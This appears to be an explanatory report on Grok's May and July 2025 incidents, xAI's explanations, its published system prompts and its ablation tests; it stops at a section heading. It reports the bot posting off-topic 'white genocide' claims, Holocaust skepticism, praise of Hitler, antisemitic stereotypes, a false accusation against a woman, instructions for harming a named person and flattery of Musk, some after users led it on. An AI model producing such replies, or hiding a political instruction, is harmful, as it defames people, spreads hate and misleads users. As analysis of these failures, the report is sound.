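# Why Grok Posted About "White Genocide" and "MechaHitler" in 2025: Owner Instruction, Rogue Edit or Emergent Drift

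## Grok's replies in May and July 2025 and three explanations for them

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It has its own app and website, and xAI sells software developers access to the underlying model. Many people came across it on X, formerly Twitter, where the @grok account answers anyone who tags it in a post. xAI took over X, which Musk already owned, in March 2025 in a deal worth $33 billion, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to other chatbots, which he regards as left-leaning.

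Twice in 2025 the @grok account published replies that xAI later disowned. On 14 May it inserted remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and television. On 8 July it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the first episode to an unauthorized edit and the second to a software update that brought back old instructions. Some outside observers suspected Elon Musk, and others thought nobody fully controlled the model. SpaceX, Musk's rocket firm, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

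### How the @grok bot produces a reply

A user tags @grok in a post on X, often replying to someone else's post with a question like "is this true?" Software then collects the user's post, the posts above it in the thread and sometimes the results of a search of X or the web. It adds the system prompt, which is text that the developer places before a user's message to tell the model how to behave. All of this goes to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next word and that writes an answer by doing so repeatedly. The software then posts the answer on X, often in under 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025), *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The answer is now part of the thread, so when someone tags Grok further down, the model may receive its own earlier answer as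 input.

xAI described part of this arrangement in a thread of July 2025, which a Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces. Engineers test a new language model by itself. They then connect it to what xAI calls the @grok functionality, which includes a system prompt written for X and a set of tools, and test the combination against the range of people who use the site. The Grok app draws on xAI's language models too, but not through the @grok bot's machinery. A fault in that machinery can therefore appear on X and nowhere else.

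A system prompt influences a model's replies but does not determine them as code determines what a computer does. Markers separate the developer's text from a stranger's post, and the model is trained to give the developer's text more weight, but both affect its predictions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that these models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". The same instruction can produce a harmless joke in one thread and an offensive one in another.

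People can change what the bot posts, deliberately or by accident, at several points along this route. The deepest is training, where developers can alter the data from which the model learns or fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use as training material, and Czopek found numerous falsehoods among the replies. Developers can also change the internal features of a trained model directly. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found the features that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot Claude and amplified them, after which Claude mentioned the bridge in answers on almost anything. *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a Platformer newsletter column on the May episode, contrasted that experiment with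 editing a prompt, which takes far less work.

An employee with access can quickly change a sentence in the system prompt, and the new text then accompanies every question. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Such edits are routine across the industry. Drew Breunig reviewed Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many "hotfixes", snippets inserted to patch a problem after release, according to Platformer.

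The upstream code path is less visible. This software runs before the model, assembles the text it receives, and can add its own instructions. After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a file-sharing site for programmers that records every revision. But the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts does not appear anywhere in that published history. Either the upstream code added the sentence, as xAI maintains, or xAI's public file was incomplete. In both cases, a reader of the file would not have known what the model was receiving.

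People outside xAI can add to the thread and the search results. Days after the July episode, xAI admitted that Grok 4, its newest model, had a problem with the question "What is your surname?". Having no surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Willison reproduced the admission on his weblog. No employee had to order that answer or edit anything to get it. xAI's developers had some notion of the risk. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the system prompt they published in May included a warning to the model that the results "are NOT your beliefs".

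Finally, xAI can filter a reply before posting it or delete it later. A missing or weak filter helps explain how Grok's praise of Hitler reached the public, but not why Grok wrote it.

### The South Africa replies of 14 May

xAI said someone altered Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 AM PST on Wednesday 14 May. (California is on daylight time in May, so the local time may have been 4:15.) The replies that drew attention continued for several hours that day.

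Grok's replies about South Africa came in response to ordinary questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) opens with a baseball podcast asking about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Another user asked whether a claim about the pitcher Max Scherzer's pay was accurate and got a reply that did not mention baseball. A third asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then turned to South Africa and the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer". Wired, which Platformer quoted, often saw replies like this one that began on the subject and then left it.

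"White genocide" is the claim that white South Africans, and white farmers in particular, are the victims of a deliberate campaign of killing. Czopek found no evidence that the state has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted the claim for some time. Earlier that week, the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans. The reply about Scherzer stopped short of endorsing the claim. It called it "highly debated", cited a group that reports high murder rates on farms, and mentioned that South African courts and officials had rejected it.

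Within a few hours the replies stopped and many were deleted. AFP reported that Grok itself had deleted them, which presumably means staff who controlled the account did; Platformer wrote only that "someone" had. Much of what the public knows about the episode comes from screenshots and from replies that reporters copied before the deletions. xAI did not answer questions from the press for more than a day, then posted an explanation late on Thursday 15 May that did not name the person who made the edit.

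Later that week, Grok told a user that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". Czopek classed the reply as Holocaust denial.

### The "MechaHitler" replies of 8 July

The July episode had a longer run-up. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. On Friday 4 July, he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. According to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, the company uploaded new prompt lines to GitHub on Sunday 6 July, including an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

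Another change followed at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, this time in the upstream code path. xAI disclosed it only afterwards, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) covers. According to xAI, the update added discarded instructions to the text the model received and stayed live for 16 hours.

The worst of the posts appeared during those hours. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had described the children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". In one widely seen thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot from a video, tagged an X account as hers, and accused her of celebrating the deaths. It then said of the surname Steinberg "every damn time", a catchphrase that antisemites use when a Jewish name comes up. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that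 the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a string of stereotypes. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the flood, and the woman in it seems to have had nothing to do with the account Grok tagged.

Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, shared Grok's posts with approval. Beneath his post, a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem". Grok named Hitler and, when asked a follow-up question, described measures taken from the Holocaust as effective. Neo-Nazi accounts coaxed it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. It also posted instructions for harming Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and policy researcher. It repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the videogame *Wolfenstein*,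 and later described that as "pure satire". Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

xAI staff noticed the replies on the morning of Tuesday 8 July and switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM Pacific time, 6:13 PM in New York. That agrees with the stated 16 hours and clears up an apparent conflict in the press, where some reports have the shutdown in the afternoon and others in the evening. It was less clean than xAI's timestamp suggests: NPR saw the text replies end first while the bot went on generating images for a time. At about 7 PM Eastern the Grok account announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had acted to block hate speech before publication. That night the company also deleted the prompt line about politically incorrect claims, as the GitHub record shows.

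On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI released Grok 4, a launch it had planned before the incident. By then Turkey had blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI published its full apology, including its account of the code path, late on 11 July.

Two changes overlapped on 8 July, one in a public file and one in code that outsiders could not see. NPR, writing before xAI's apology, connected the posts with the line in the public file, while xAI blames the hidden code change. xAI withdrew both changes at nearly the same time, so the end of the episode does not show which mattered more.

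### Three explanations and the questions behind them

Owner instruction means that Musk, or someone acting on his wishes, ordered or approved the change that caused the posts. Rogue edit means that an employee changed Grok's instructions without approval. Emergent drift means that nobody asked for the posts and they arose from training, context or side effects of other changes.

The three explanations concern different questions, so more than one can be true of the same episode. Owner instruction is about who wanted a change. Rogue edit is mainly about whether the change went through the company's procedures or around them. Emergent drift is about whether anyone intended the posts themselves. A full account of either episode has to answer all three questions, because answering one leaves much of the others unanswered.

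In a hypothetical case, an executive wants the bot to sound less corporate and, with the owner's approval, has an engineer add an instruction to match the tone of the post it is answering. Colleagues review and approve the instruction. On the first day, a user tags the bot in a joke about a football club, and it jokes back, as the executive had hoped. Then another user tags it in a sneer about Jewish surnames. The software sends the model the new instruction together with that post, which makes a sneering reply much more likely than it was the day before, and the bot publishes one. When a third user tags the bot lower in the thread, the tone to be matched is partly the bot's own, so its next reply goes further.

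The executive wanted the change on the owner's behalf, and it went through the approved process, but no one at the company intended the antisemitic replies. Owner instruction and emergent drift are therefore both true of this case, and rogue edit is false. If the engineer had secretly added the same line to please himself, rogue edit and emergent drift would both be true.

The mechanism in the example is close to one that xAI reported for July. The company said that the revived instructions, among other effects, made the bot "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings, including any hate speech" in a thread. Somebody at xAI must have written those instructions for a purpose, even if they came back by accident, as the company says. A milder case had occurred that spring with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI deliberately shipped an update, after which the chatbot became conspicuously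 flattering, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was rolling the update back.

Intention also comes in degrees. A person who orders a change may want the result, may foresee it and not mind, or may never have thought of it. Mahadevan thought that anyone who turns up the dial for political incorrectness will get "a flood of politically incorrect posts". If he is right, whoever approved the public July line could have expected some kind of offensive replies without wanting praise of Hitler. Owner instruction would then be a correct explanation, as would emergent drift for the worst posts, but the person who gave the order would be more to blame than the executive in the invented case.

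xAI concedes that somebody told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic in May, so the subject of the replies was deliberate. But it is hard to see why a person who wanted to spread a claim about South Africa would want it under a question about a shortstop, where everyone would notice. Platformer remarked that the irrelevance "all but ensured" that the project would backfire on the company. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, called the May behaviour "one particular absurd quirk" and distinguished it from the much broader collapse in July.

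Owner instruction and a rogue edit can also be hard to tell apart. xAI said the May edit had circumvented its code review, which would be true whether an engineer skipped review because Musk had privately asked for the change or acted alone. By the definitions above, the first would be owner instruction and the second a rogue edit, although xAI could truthfully call both unauthorized. If an employee guesses what the owner would like and makes the change unasked, that also counts as a rogue edit, because nobody with authority ordered or approved it, even if the owner was pleased with it afterwards.

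## What xAI and Musk said had happened

In February 2025, xAI blamed an employee for an embarrassing change to Grok's instructions. Outsiders could read the changed instruction while Grok was still using it, but they could not do the same with the May edit or the code that xAI blamed in July.

### The February edit

xAI released Grok 3, then its most advanced model, in the middle of February. Users soon got it to answer that Donald Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI who ran its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and staff added a line to the prompt to keep Grok off the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok was also naming Musk as the biggest source of misinformation on X.

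Within days, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of another new line in the prompt, which instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real and wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company, thinking it would help. In another post he described this person as a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also wrote that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point", according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

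Users could read the instruction and check whether it had been removed, but they had only Babuschkin's word for who wrote it, why, and that Musk was not involved. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Another X user, Chet Long, replied that of course they could not and that Babuschkin was doing "damage control", but he gave no evidence. The Decoder reported a slightly different version, in which the line slipped past a review before a larger update went live. If so, the employee may have followed the procedure rather than changing the live prompt alone, and the reviewers failed to spot the line.

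Babuschkin also presented the episode as a success for openness, because users had been able to find the problem. Grok's prompt included an instruction never to display the prompt itself. He said this was meant to keep the model from accidentally pasting its instructions into answers.

In April, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both answered that this was hard to determine, however the reporter phrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. About two months after xAI withdrew the instruction, Grok was therefore giving the kind of answer the instruction would have produced. The Decoder took the consistency of the answers as a sign that xAI had deliberately adjusted Grok in some other way. Different search results or a routine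 model update could also have produced these answers.

If Babuschkin was right about the February case, a single employee could put a political instruction into the live prompt, which makes xAI's later explanation for May more plausible. But the case also shows that xAI was ready to blame an individual within a day or so, without publishing its evidence. And the employee Babuschkin described was guessing at what would help Musk, which makes this a rogue edit that served Musk's interests whether or not he knew of it.

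### The May statement

xAI's statement on the South Africa replies is short, and VentureBeat reproduces it. The company called the edit an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on X. The change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated xAI's policies and "core values". Whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review, the step at which colleagues check a change before it goes live. xAI added that it had investigated thoroughly, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that it had reversed the change.

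xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI did not name the author of the edit, give a motive or mention South Africa. It also did not say that an employee was responsible, though its promise to restrict employees implies this. The phrase "rogue employee" comes from a joking reply by Grok. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved. VentureBeat thought that a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment were all still possible. Babuschkin had disclosed more in February, when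 users already had the text.

The biggest gap in xAI's account is the wording of the edit. The company described what Grok was supposed to say, but not when it was supposed to say it. If the edit told Grok to give a certain answer whenever a user asked about South Africa, it was clumsy propaganda, and the answer's appearance under questions about baseball was a malfunction. If the edit told Grok to raise the subject in every reply, it worked as written, and its author must have wanted attention or been very careless. xAI could have settled this by publishing one or two sentences. It put its standing prompts on GitHub that week, but its statement did not include the text of the edit.

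Outsiders can check some of xAI's account. Posts on X are timestamped, so an off-topic reply about South Africa from well before 3:15 AM would count against xAI's timing, though the deletions made such replies harder to find. According to Engadget, CNBC got the same kind of reply from Grok during the episode, so the replies were not simply forged screenshots. Neither check shows whether the change was "unauthorized". The evidence for that would be in xAI's review records and any notes its investigators made, and the company published neither with its statement.

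### The July statement

xAI's earliest public reaction to the "MechaHitler" posts pointed to training. The announcement that the Grok account made on the evening of 8 July thanked X's users for helping the company to "update the model where training could be improved", as CBS News quotes it. thezvi commented that "None of this works that way". The sentence may have been boilerplate that someone wrote in a hurry, but it is the opposite of what xAI said three days later.

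By then xAI had traced the cause to the upstream code path, where it said the update of 7 July had "unexpectedly" brought back retired instructions. It called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said no other service running on its models had been affected. It said it had disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage".

The copy of the statement on *groks instructies* lists eleven revived instructions. Several are routine, such as replying in the language of the post, leaving out links and making no promises to the user. Others describe a character, telling Grok to be "maximally based", online slang for saying unpopular things without apology, and "extremely skeptical", with no blind deference to mainstream authority or media. xAI blamed three of the eleven. It said its engineers had identified them through ablations, experiments that remove one component at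 a time to see which causes an effect, but it gave no figures. The exact wording is also slightly uncertain, because xAI quotes one of the three lines in two versions and paraphrases another inside quotation marks, so anyone rerunning the experiment would have to choose which wording to test.

This account is much fuller than the one for May, but xAI did not say who had written the old instructions, for what purpose, or when the bot had last run on them. It also did not say why it had retired them. That matters for blame, because xAI would have known what to expect from their return if it had dropped them for producing ugly replies, but might not have if it had dropped them in a routine rewrite.

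The history of those instructions could also test the explanation. If the bot had once run on the same eleven lines without praising Hitler, the lines alone cannot account for 8 July, and the model, the rest of the prompt, or the way users provoked the bot must have changed in the meantime. xAI has the dates, and if it published them, anyone could search X for the bot's replies from that period.

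xAI also did not explain what the 7 July update was for or whether anyone had tested it. The testing that xAI described in the same statement covers new models and prompts, and the company did not say whether changes to the surrounding code go through it. It is therefore unclear whether the update skipped the tests or passed them. The statement also omits the 6 July edits to the public prompt and the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI deleted on the night of the shutdown.

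Any user of the Grok app could test the claim that nothing else was affected, and thezvi reported at the time that by all accounts only the public bot had gone wrong. This supports xAI because a faulty model would probably have misbehaved in the app as well. It is weaker support for the hidden-code explanation, since an instruction written only for the X bot, or a separately trained version of the model connected only to that bot, would have produced the same pattern.

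### Musk's remarks

Musk gave his own explanations before and after the company's. In his 9 July post calling Grok "too compliant", he added that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Soon afterwards, before xAI had published its account, he blamed "a system prompt regression", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reported. In programming, a regression happens when a change breaks something that used to work, so his explanation roughly matched the one xAI later announced.

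The two remarks fit xAI's account well enough. Instructions to match the tone of a thread would make a bot compliant, and users did lead it on, as PC Gamer conceded. But Musk emphasized the users' manipulation, while xAI's engineers admitted that their own instructions had told the bot to go along with it. Musk used the same defense later, after Grok called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, writing that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the bot. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that he did not explain how plain questions could be adversarial.

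On 12 July, within a day of xAI's statement, Musk published a post that seems to contradict it. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "mechahitler" and a left-wing Grok, which he described with a string of insults. He had spent several hours trying to solve this through the system prompt, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model ...". A foundation model is the model that a company first trains on a large amount of text and then adapts into products. He expected the next one, V7, to be much better. Maginative (2025) reproduces the post in an article about the apology, and that context makes the post look like a second diagnosis of the events of 8 July.

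Its wording suggests that Musk was talking about the continuing, so far unsuccessful effort to give Grok the politics he wanted, rather than the change that had set off the posts. He named two opposite faults, and on 8 July the bot showed only one of them. The following day he complained that the internet contained a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a smaller one of right-wing nonsense and not much between them. ForkLog (2025) reports that, before the incident, he had promised to rewrite "all human knowledge" for training because there was too much garbage in any base model. Musk may also have been thinking of Grok 4, which was out by 12 July and had its own "MechaHitler" problem over the surname question. AFP, in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), described Grok 4 as unrelated to the update of 7 July.

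If Musk did mean the 8 July posts, his account conflicts less with xAI's than it seems to. When xAI called the cause independent of the model, it was referring to the code that changed on the night of 7 July. Musk would have been describing a weakness in the model that made it easy for such a change to produce those posts. The programmer Ian Bicking made a similar point about the public prompt line, in a comment that Willison quoted. He found it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update alone, because other companies' models cannot be pushed into Nazism by a small change to their instructions.

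The two accounts differ on whether the problem was fixed. xAI said it had deleted the revived lines and retested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had set it off, to confirm "that the issue was resolved". Musk's post implies that the problem he called "mechahitler" had still not been solved in the prompt. Both could be right if deleting the eleven lines removed the trigger but left a broader tendency in place. Musk's post also suggests that he was working on the prompt himself.

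### Whether xAI kept its May promises

xAI did publish its prompts, and continued to do so. Outsiders could follow the edits of early July on GitHub as they happened. In the middle of the month, after users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering, xAI changed the prompt and pointed to the revision, which Willison linked. It edited the public file again after the episode of flattery, according to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*.

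xAI had also promised that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". Yet by the company's own account, the bot ran for 16 hours in July on eleven instructions that nobody outside xAI could see. The company may not have considered text added by upstream code a prompt change, though it affects the model in much the same way. xAI responded by promising to publish the bot's new system prompt as well.

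It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise to stop employees from modifying the prompt without approval, because the July instructions came in through a code update, which the promise did not clearly cover. Colleagues may have reviewed that update and missed its side effect, as reviewers reportedly missed the February line. After July, xAI said it had added more "pre-release processes", which amounts to an admission that the existing ones were not enough.

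On 8 July, by xAI's own timings, at least three hours passed between its staff noticing the bad replies in the morning and switching the bot off in the afternoon, and the bot kept posting in between. A monitoring team that works around the clock and can respond quickly should have acted sooner, unless it needed permission to turn off a popular product. In March 2026, X was "urgently investigating" new racist posts that users had prompted Grok to write, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). A monitoring team can only catch such posts after they appear, and the summary does not include how long these stayed up.

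## The published instructions and tests that replayed them

Before May 2025, outsiders could read Grok's system prompt only by getting Grok to output it. During the February episode, Babuschkin wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected "because we believe users should be able to see" what the company asks of Grok. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that he later deleted the post. In mid-May the company began uploading the prompts to GitHub. Neowin called this a first for a frontier AI company, though *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* listed Anthropic among the few companies that also publish theirs.

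The repository is one of the few pieces of evidence about the July incident that xAI produced before it had to explain what happened. Reporters and researchers have used it to date the edits, check the company's account against its own files, and rerun old versions of the prompt.

### What a reader of the repository can see

The company now appears on GitHub as SpaceXAI and describes the repository as prompts for "our Grok chat assistant" and for the @grok bot. Each product has its own files, so an edit to one product's prompts need not affect the other's. Most of the files are templates in Jinja, a templating language, with fixed sentences, slots that software fills in and conditions that it checks for each request. The public can read the fixed sentences, but not what went into the slots for a particular thread or any text that other code added around the template.

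GitHub records the minute at which somebody uploads a revision, but Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he urged the company to automate the uploads. Until it did, the bot could start using a sentence hours before that sentence appeared in public. The history also doesn't show who asked for an edit, and it begins after xAI had reversed the change of 14 May. The text behind the South Africa replies is therefore missing from the file, and it may never have been in the prompt itself.

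The first published prompt for the bot told Grok "You are extremely skeptical" and warned it against deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media. xAI published the prompt after undoing the unauthorized edit, so the company chose this wording itself. The wording did not settle how Grok would answer, however. On 15 May Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, but on 21 May The Decoder found it answering questions about the Holocaust and South Africa from mainstream academic sources, apparently with the skeptical passage still in place.

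### The July edits

At 7:01 PM Eastern time (4:01 PM in California) on Sunday 6 July, xAI uploaded the instructions that later drew most of the suspicion. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a report in The Verge, quoted them. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI told Grok to look for "diverse sources representing all parties" and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", adding that Grok need not repeat this to the user. Answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were "well substantiated". xAI also told Grok not to mention its instructions unless a user asked directly.

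In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the programmer Lucas Hansen compared Grok's July prompt with the May version. Hansen cofounded CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI's capabilities and dangers. The May prompt warned Grok not to defer to the media automatically, while the July prompt told it to assume the media were biased, which Hansen thought was more aggressive. He dated the change to Monday rather than Sunday, perhaps because that was when people noticed it.

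After the shutdown on 8 July, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI gave the bot a new prompt on 11 July that told it to be more independent and not to take secondary sources, including the mainstream press, on trust. Four days later, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed the bot to be politically incorrect.

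| Date in 2025 (Pacific time) | Change to the text the bot received | Could the public read it then? |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | xAI publishes the prompt, including the "extremely skeptical" passage | Yes |
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 PM | xAI uploads the lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | Upstream code adds eleven retired instructions | No |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI switches the bot off, ending the 16 hours | Not applicable |
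| Tuesday 8 July, night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| Friday 11 July | xAI introduces a prompt that stresses independence and distrust of secondary sources | Yes |
| Tuesday 15 July | xAI restores the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |

### Two sets of instructions at once

Press reports often confused the public lines of 6 July with the eleven lines that the upstream code was adding at the same time, because the first set permitted "politically incorrect" claims and the second encouraged Grok to offend people who were "politically correct". *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* distinguished the two sets and noted that neither matched the prompt of the new Grok 4 assistant.

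The public line lets Grok ignore the offense a claim gives only if the claim is well substantiated. Antisemitic stereotypes do not meet that condition, although a language model may misjudge whether something does. The revived line about political correctness has no condition. It describes a character who will "tell it like it is" and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the model has to infer what such a character would write in reply to a given post. Other revived lines told the model to match the tone of that post.

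Willison noticed that the "tell it like it is" sentence is missing from the published history. The simplest explanation is that xAI retired it before the middle of May, when the history begins, which would fit the company's description of the lines as deprecated. But the revived set also includes the "extremely skeptical" passage, almost exactly as it stood in the prompt that xAI published in May, so part of the old code was still current policy, or had been until recently. xAI may also have used the whole set after May without uploading it. Because the company chose what went into the repository, its contents are not enough to rule this out.

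The order of events suggests that the revived lines triggered the worst posts. The public line allowing the bot to be politically incorrect went up on Sunday afternoon, and the upstream update went live about 31 hours later, late on Monday night. In between, the bot ran on the same model as on Tuesday and, assuming xAI had put the uploaded text to use, already had that permission. The praise of Hitler that made the news came after the upstream update. If the public line had been enough by itself, similar posts should have appeared on Sunday night and throughout Monday.

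This argument has two weaknesses. Nobody outside the company has counted Grok's replies hour by hour, so a smaller number of ugly ones on Monday could have gone unnoticed. Some of the delay may also have come from users rather than the code. Word of the new line spread on Monday and Tuesday, which gave people who wanted to see Grok say something monstrous a reason to start trying.

Grok had also produced antisemitic replies before either change was on record. Between Musk's announcement on Friday 4 July and the upload on Sunday evening, Grok wrote that "subversive tropes" in Hollywood spoil a film once the viewer knows about them. When a user asked whether a particular group was responsible, it answered yes and named Jewish executives. The Verge, which reported these replies, acknowledged that xAI might have made unpublished changes to Grok. The company may also have put the Sunday text into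 service before uploading it, or the replies may be what the existing Grok would write in response to leading questions.

In the same few days, Grok blamed deaths in the Texas floods on cuts by Trump and Musk to the weather services, and added "Facts over feelings". Those replies fit a bot that was becoming blunter in every direction better than one with an unpublished instruction to favor Musk's politics. Whatever the cause, some of the July trouble began before the upstream update that xAI blamed for it.

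### xAI's ablations

xAI's engineers performed ablations to find out which instructions had caused the bad replies. In a prompt ablation, engineers collect the threads in which the bot replied badly and rebuild everything the model had received for each one. They then have the model answer each thread many times, because it picks its words partly at random and may write something harmless on one run and something vile on the next. Next they delete a line from the prompt, repeat the process and compare how often the bad replies appear. If the bad replies become much rarer without that line, it was contributing to them.

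xAI singled out three of the eleven instructions as "operative". The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend. The second read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and then discouraged repeating what was already in the post.

xAI also listed three effects, but it attributed them to the three lines together. The lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases so that a reply would be engaging. They made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread. And they led it to put fidelity to earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing. Only for the last effect did the company point to a particular instruction, the one about tone and context. The wish to be engaging evidently belongs to the third line, and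 the reinforcement of a thread's leanings probably to the second. That leaves no effect which belongs clearly to the political line, the one that commentators found most damning.

The right explanation depends on how much each line contributed. The instructions about tone and sounding human appeared under the heading "Formatting", next to a rule on links. A company could include either without any political purpose, and a colleague reviewing the prompt might well skip that part. If those two lines caused most of the behaviour, the 8 July posts were mainly a side effect of trying to make the bot engaging, which is emergent drift. If the model needed the line encouraging it to offend, then somebody at xAI had once written a sentence that made offensive replies foreseeable, even though that sentence returned to the prompt by accident. xAI has the results that would settle this but has only identified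 the three lines.

Removing lines one at a time can also mislead. If two instructions are each enough to make the model copy a neo-Nazi's tone, the bad replies continue when engineers delete only one, so neither appears to be a cause. If the model goes wrong only when it has both, deleting either one fixes the problem, so each appears to be the sole cause. Engineers avoid this by testing combinations, though eleven lines have 2,048 possible subsets. xAI mentioned "multiple ablations and experiments", so it probably tried some combinations, but it did not list them.

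The number of replies tested also matters. On a site as large as X, a fault in a small share of replies can cause a scandal, and small shares are hard to measure. Suppose the bot wrote something hateful in 2 percent of its answers to a set of threads with all eleven lines in the prompt, and in 1 percent with one line removed. By the usual statistical standards, the engineers would need about 2,300 answers under each prompt to tell those rates apart reliably. With a few dozen answers each, they could easily have credited a line with an effect that was due to chance.

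xAI replayed posts that had triggered the bot's bad replies. Some of those threads had gone wrong by chance, and many of them would have gone better on a second run under the same instructions. A replay under a shortened prompt will therefore look better than the original even if the deleted line did nothing. Replaying the threads with the full prompt as well would provide a baseline. The simulations xAI used to confirm its fix need a baseline for the same reason, but xAI did not publish one for the replays or the simulations.

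Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told The Washington Post, in *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), that the bigger question might be whether Grok's rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were biased and flawed all along. Replaying the provocative threads with the instructions from before 6 July would have separated the two explanations, because if the bot had mostly refused, prodding alone could not have caused the rants.

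xAI also did not report whether it tested the public lines of 6 July. Engineers could have compared four versions of the prompt, with neither set of new instructions, only the public lines, only the revived lines, or both. If the public lines made no difference with or without the revived ones, xAI could have ruled them out as a cause. If the bot behaved worst with both sets, the accidental code change would have affected a prompt that a deliberate edit had already made riskier. An ablation that kept the public lines in every version could not measure their effect, so it could not distinguish these cases.

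xAI's tests could not rule out the language model as a cause, because they tested the instructions, presumably with the same model throughout. They therefore do not answer Bicking's objection that other companies' models would have withstood such a small change. The bot's later behavior also cannot confirm that xAI identified the right three lines, because the company removed all eleven and rebuilt the surrounding system.

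### The New York Times replay

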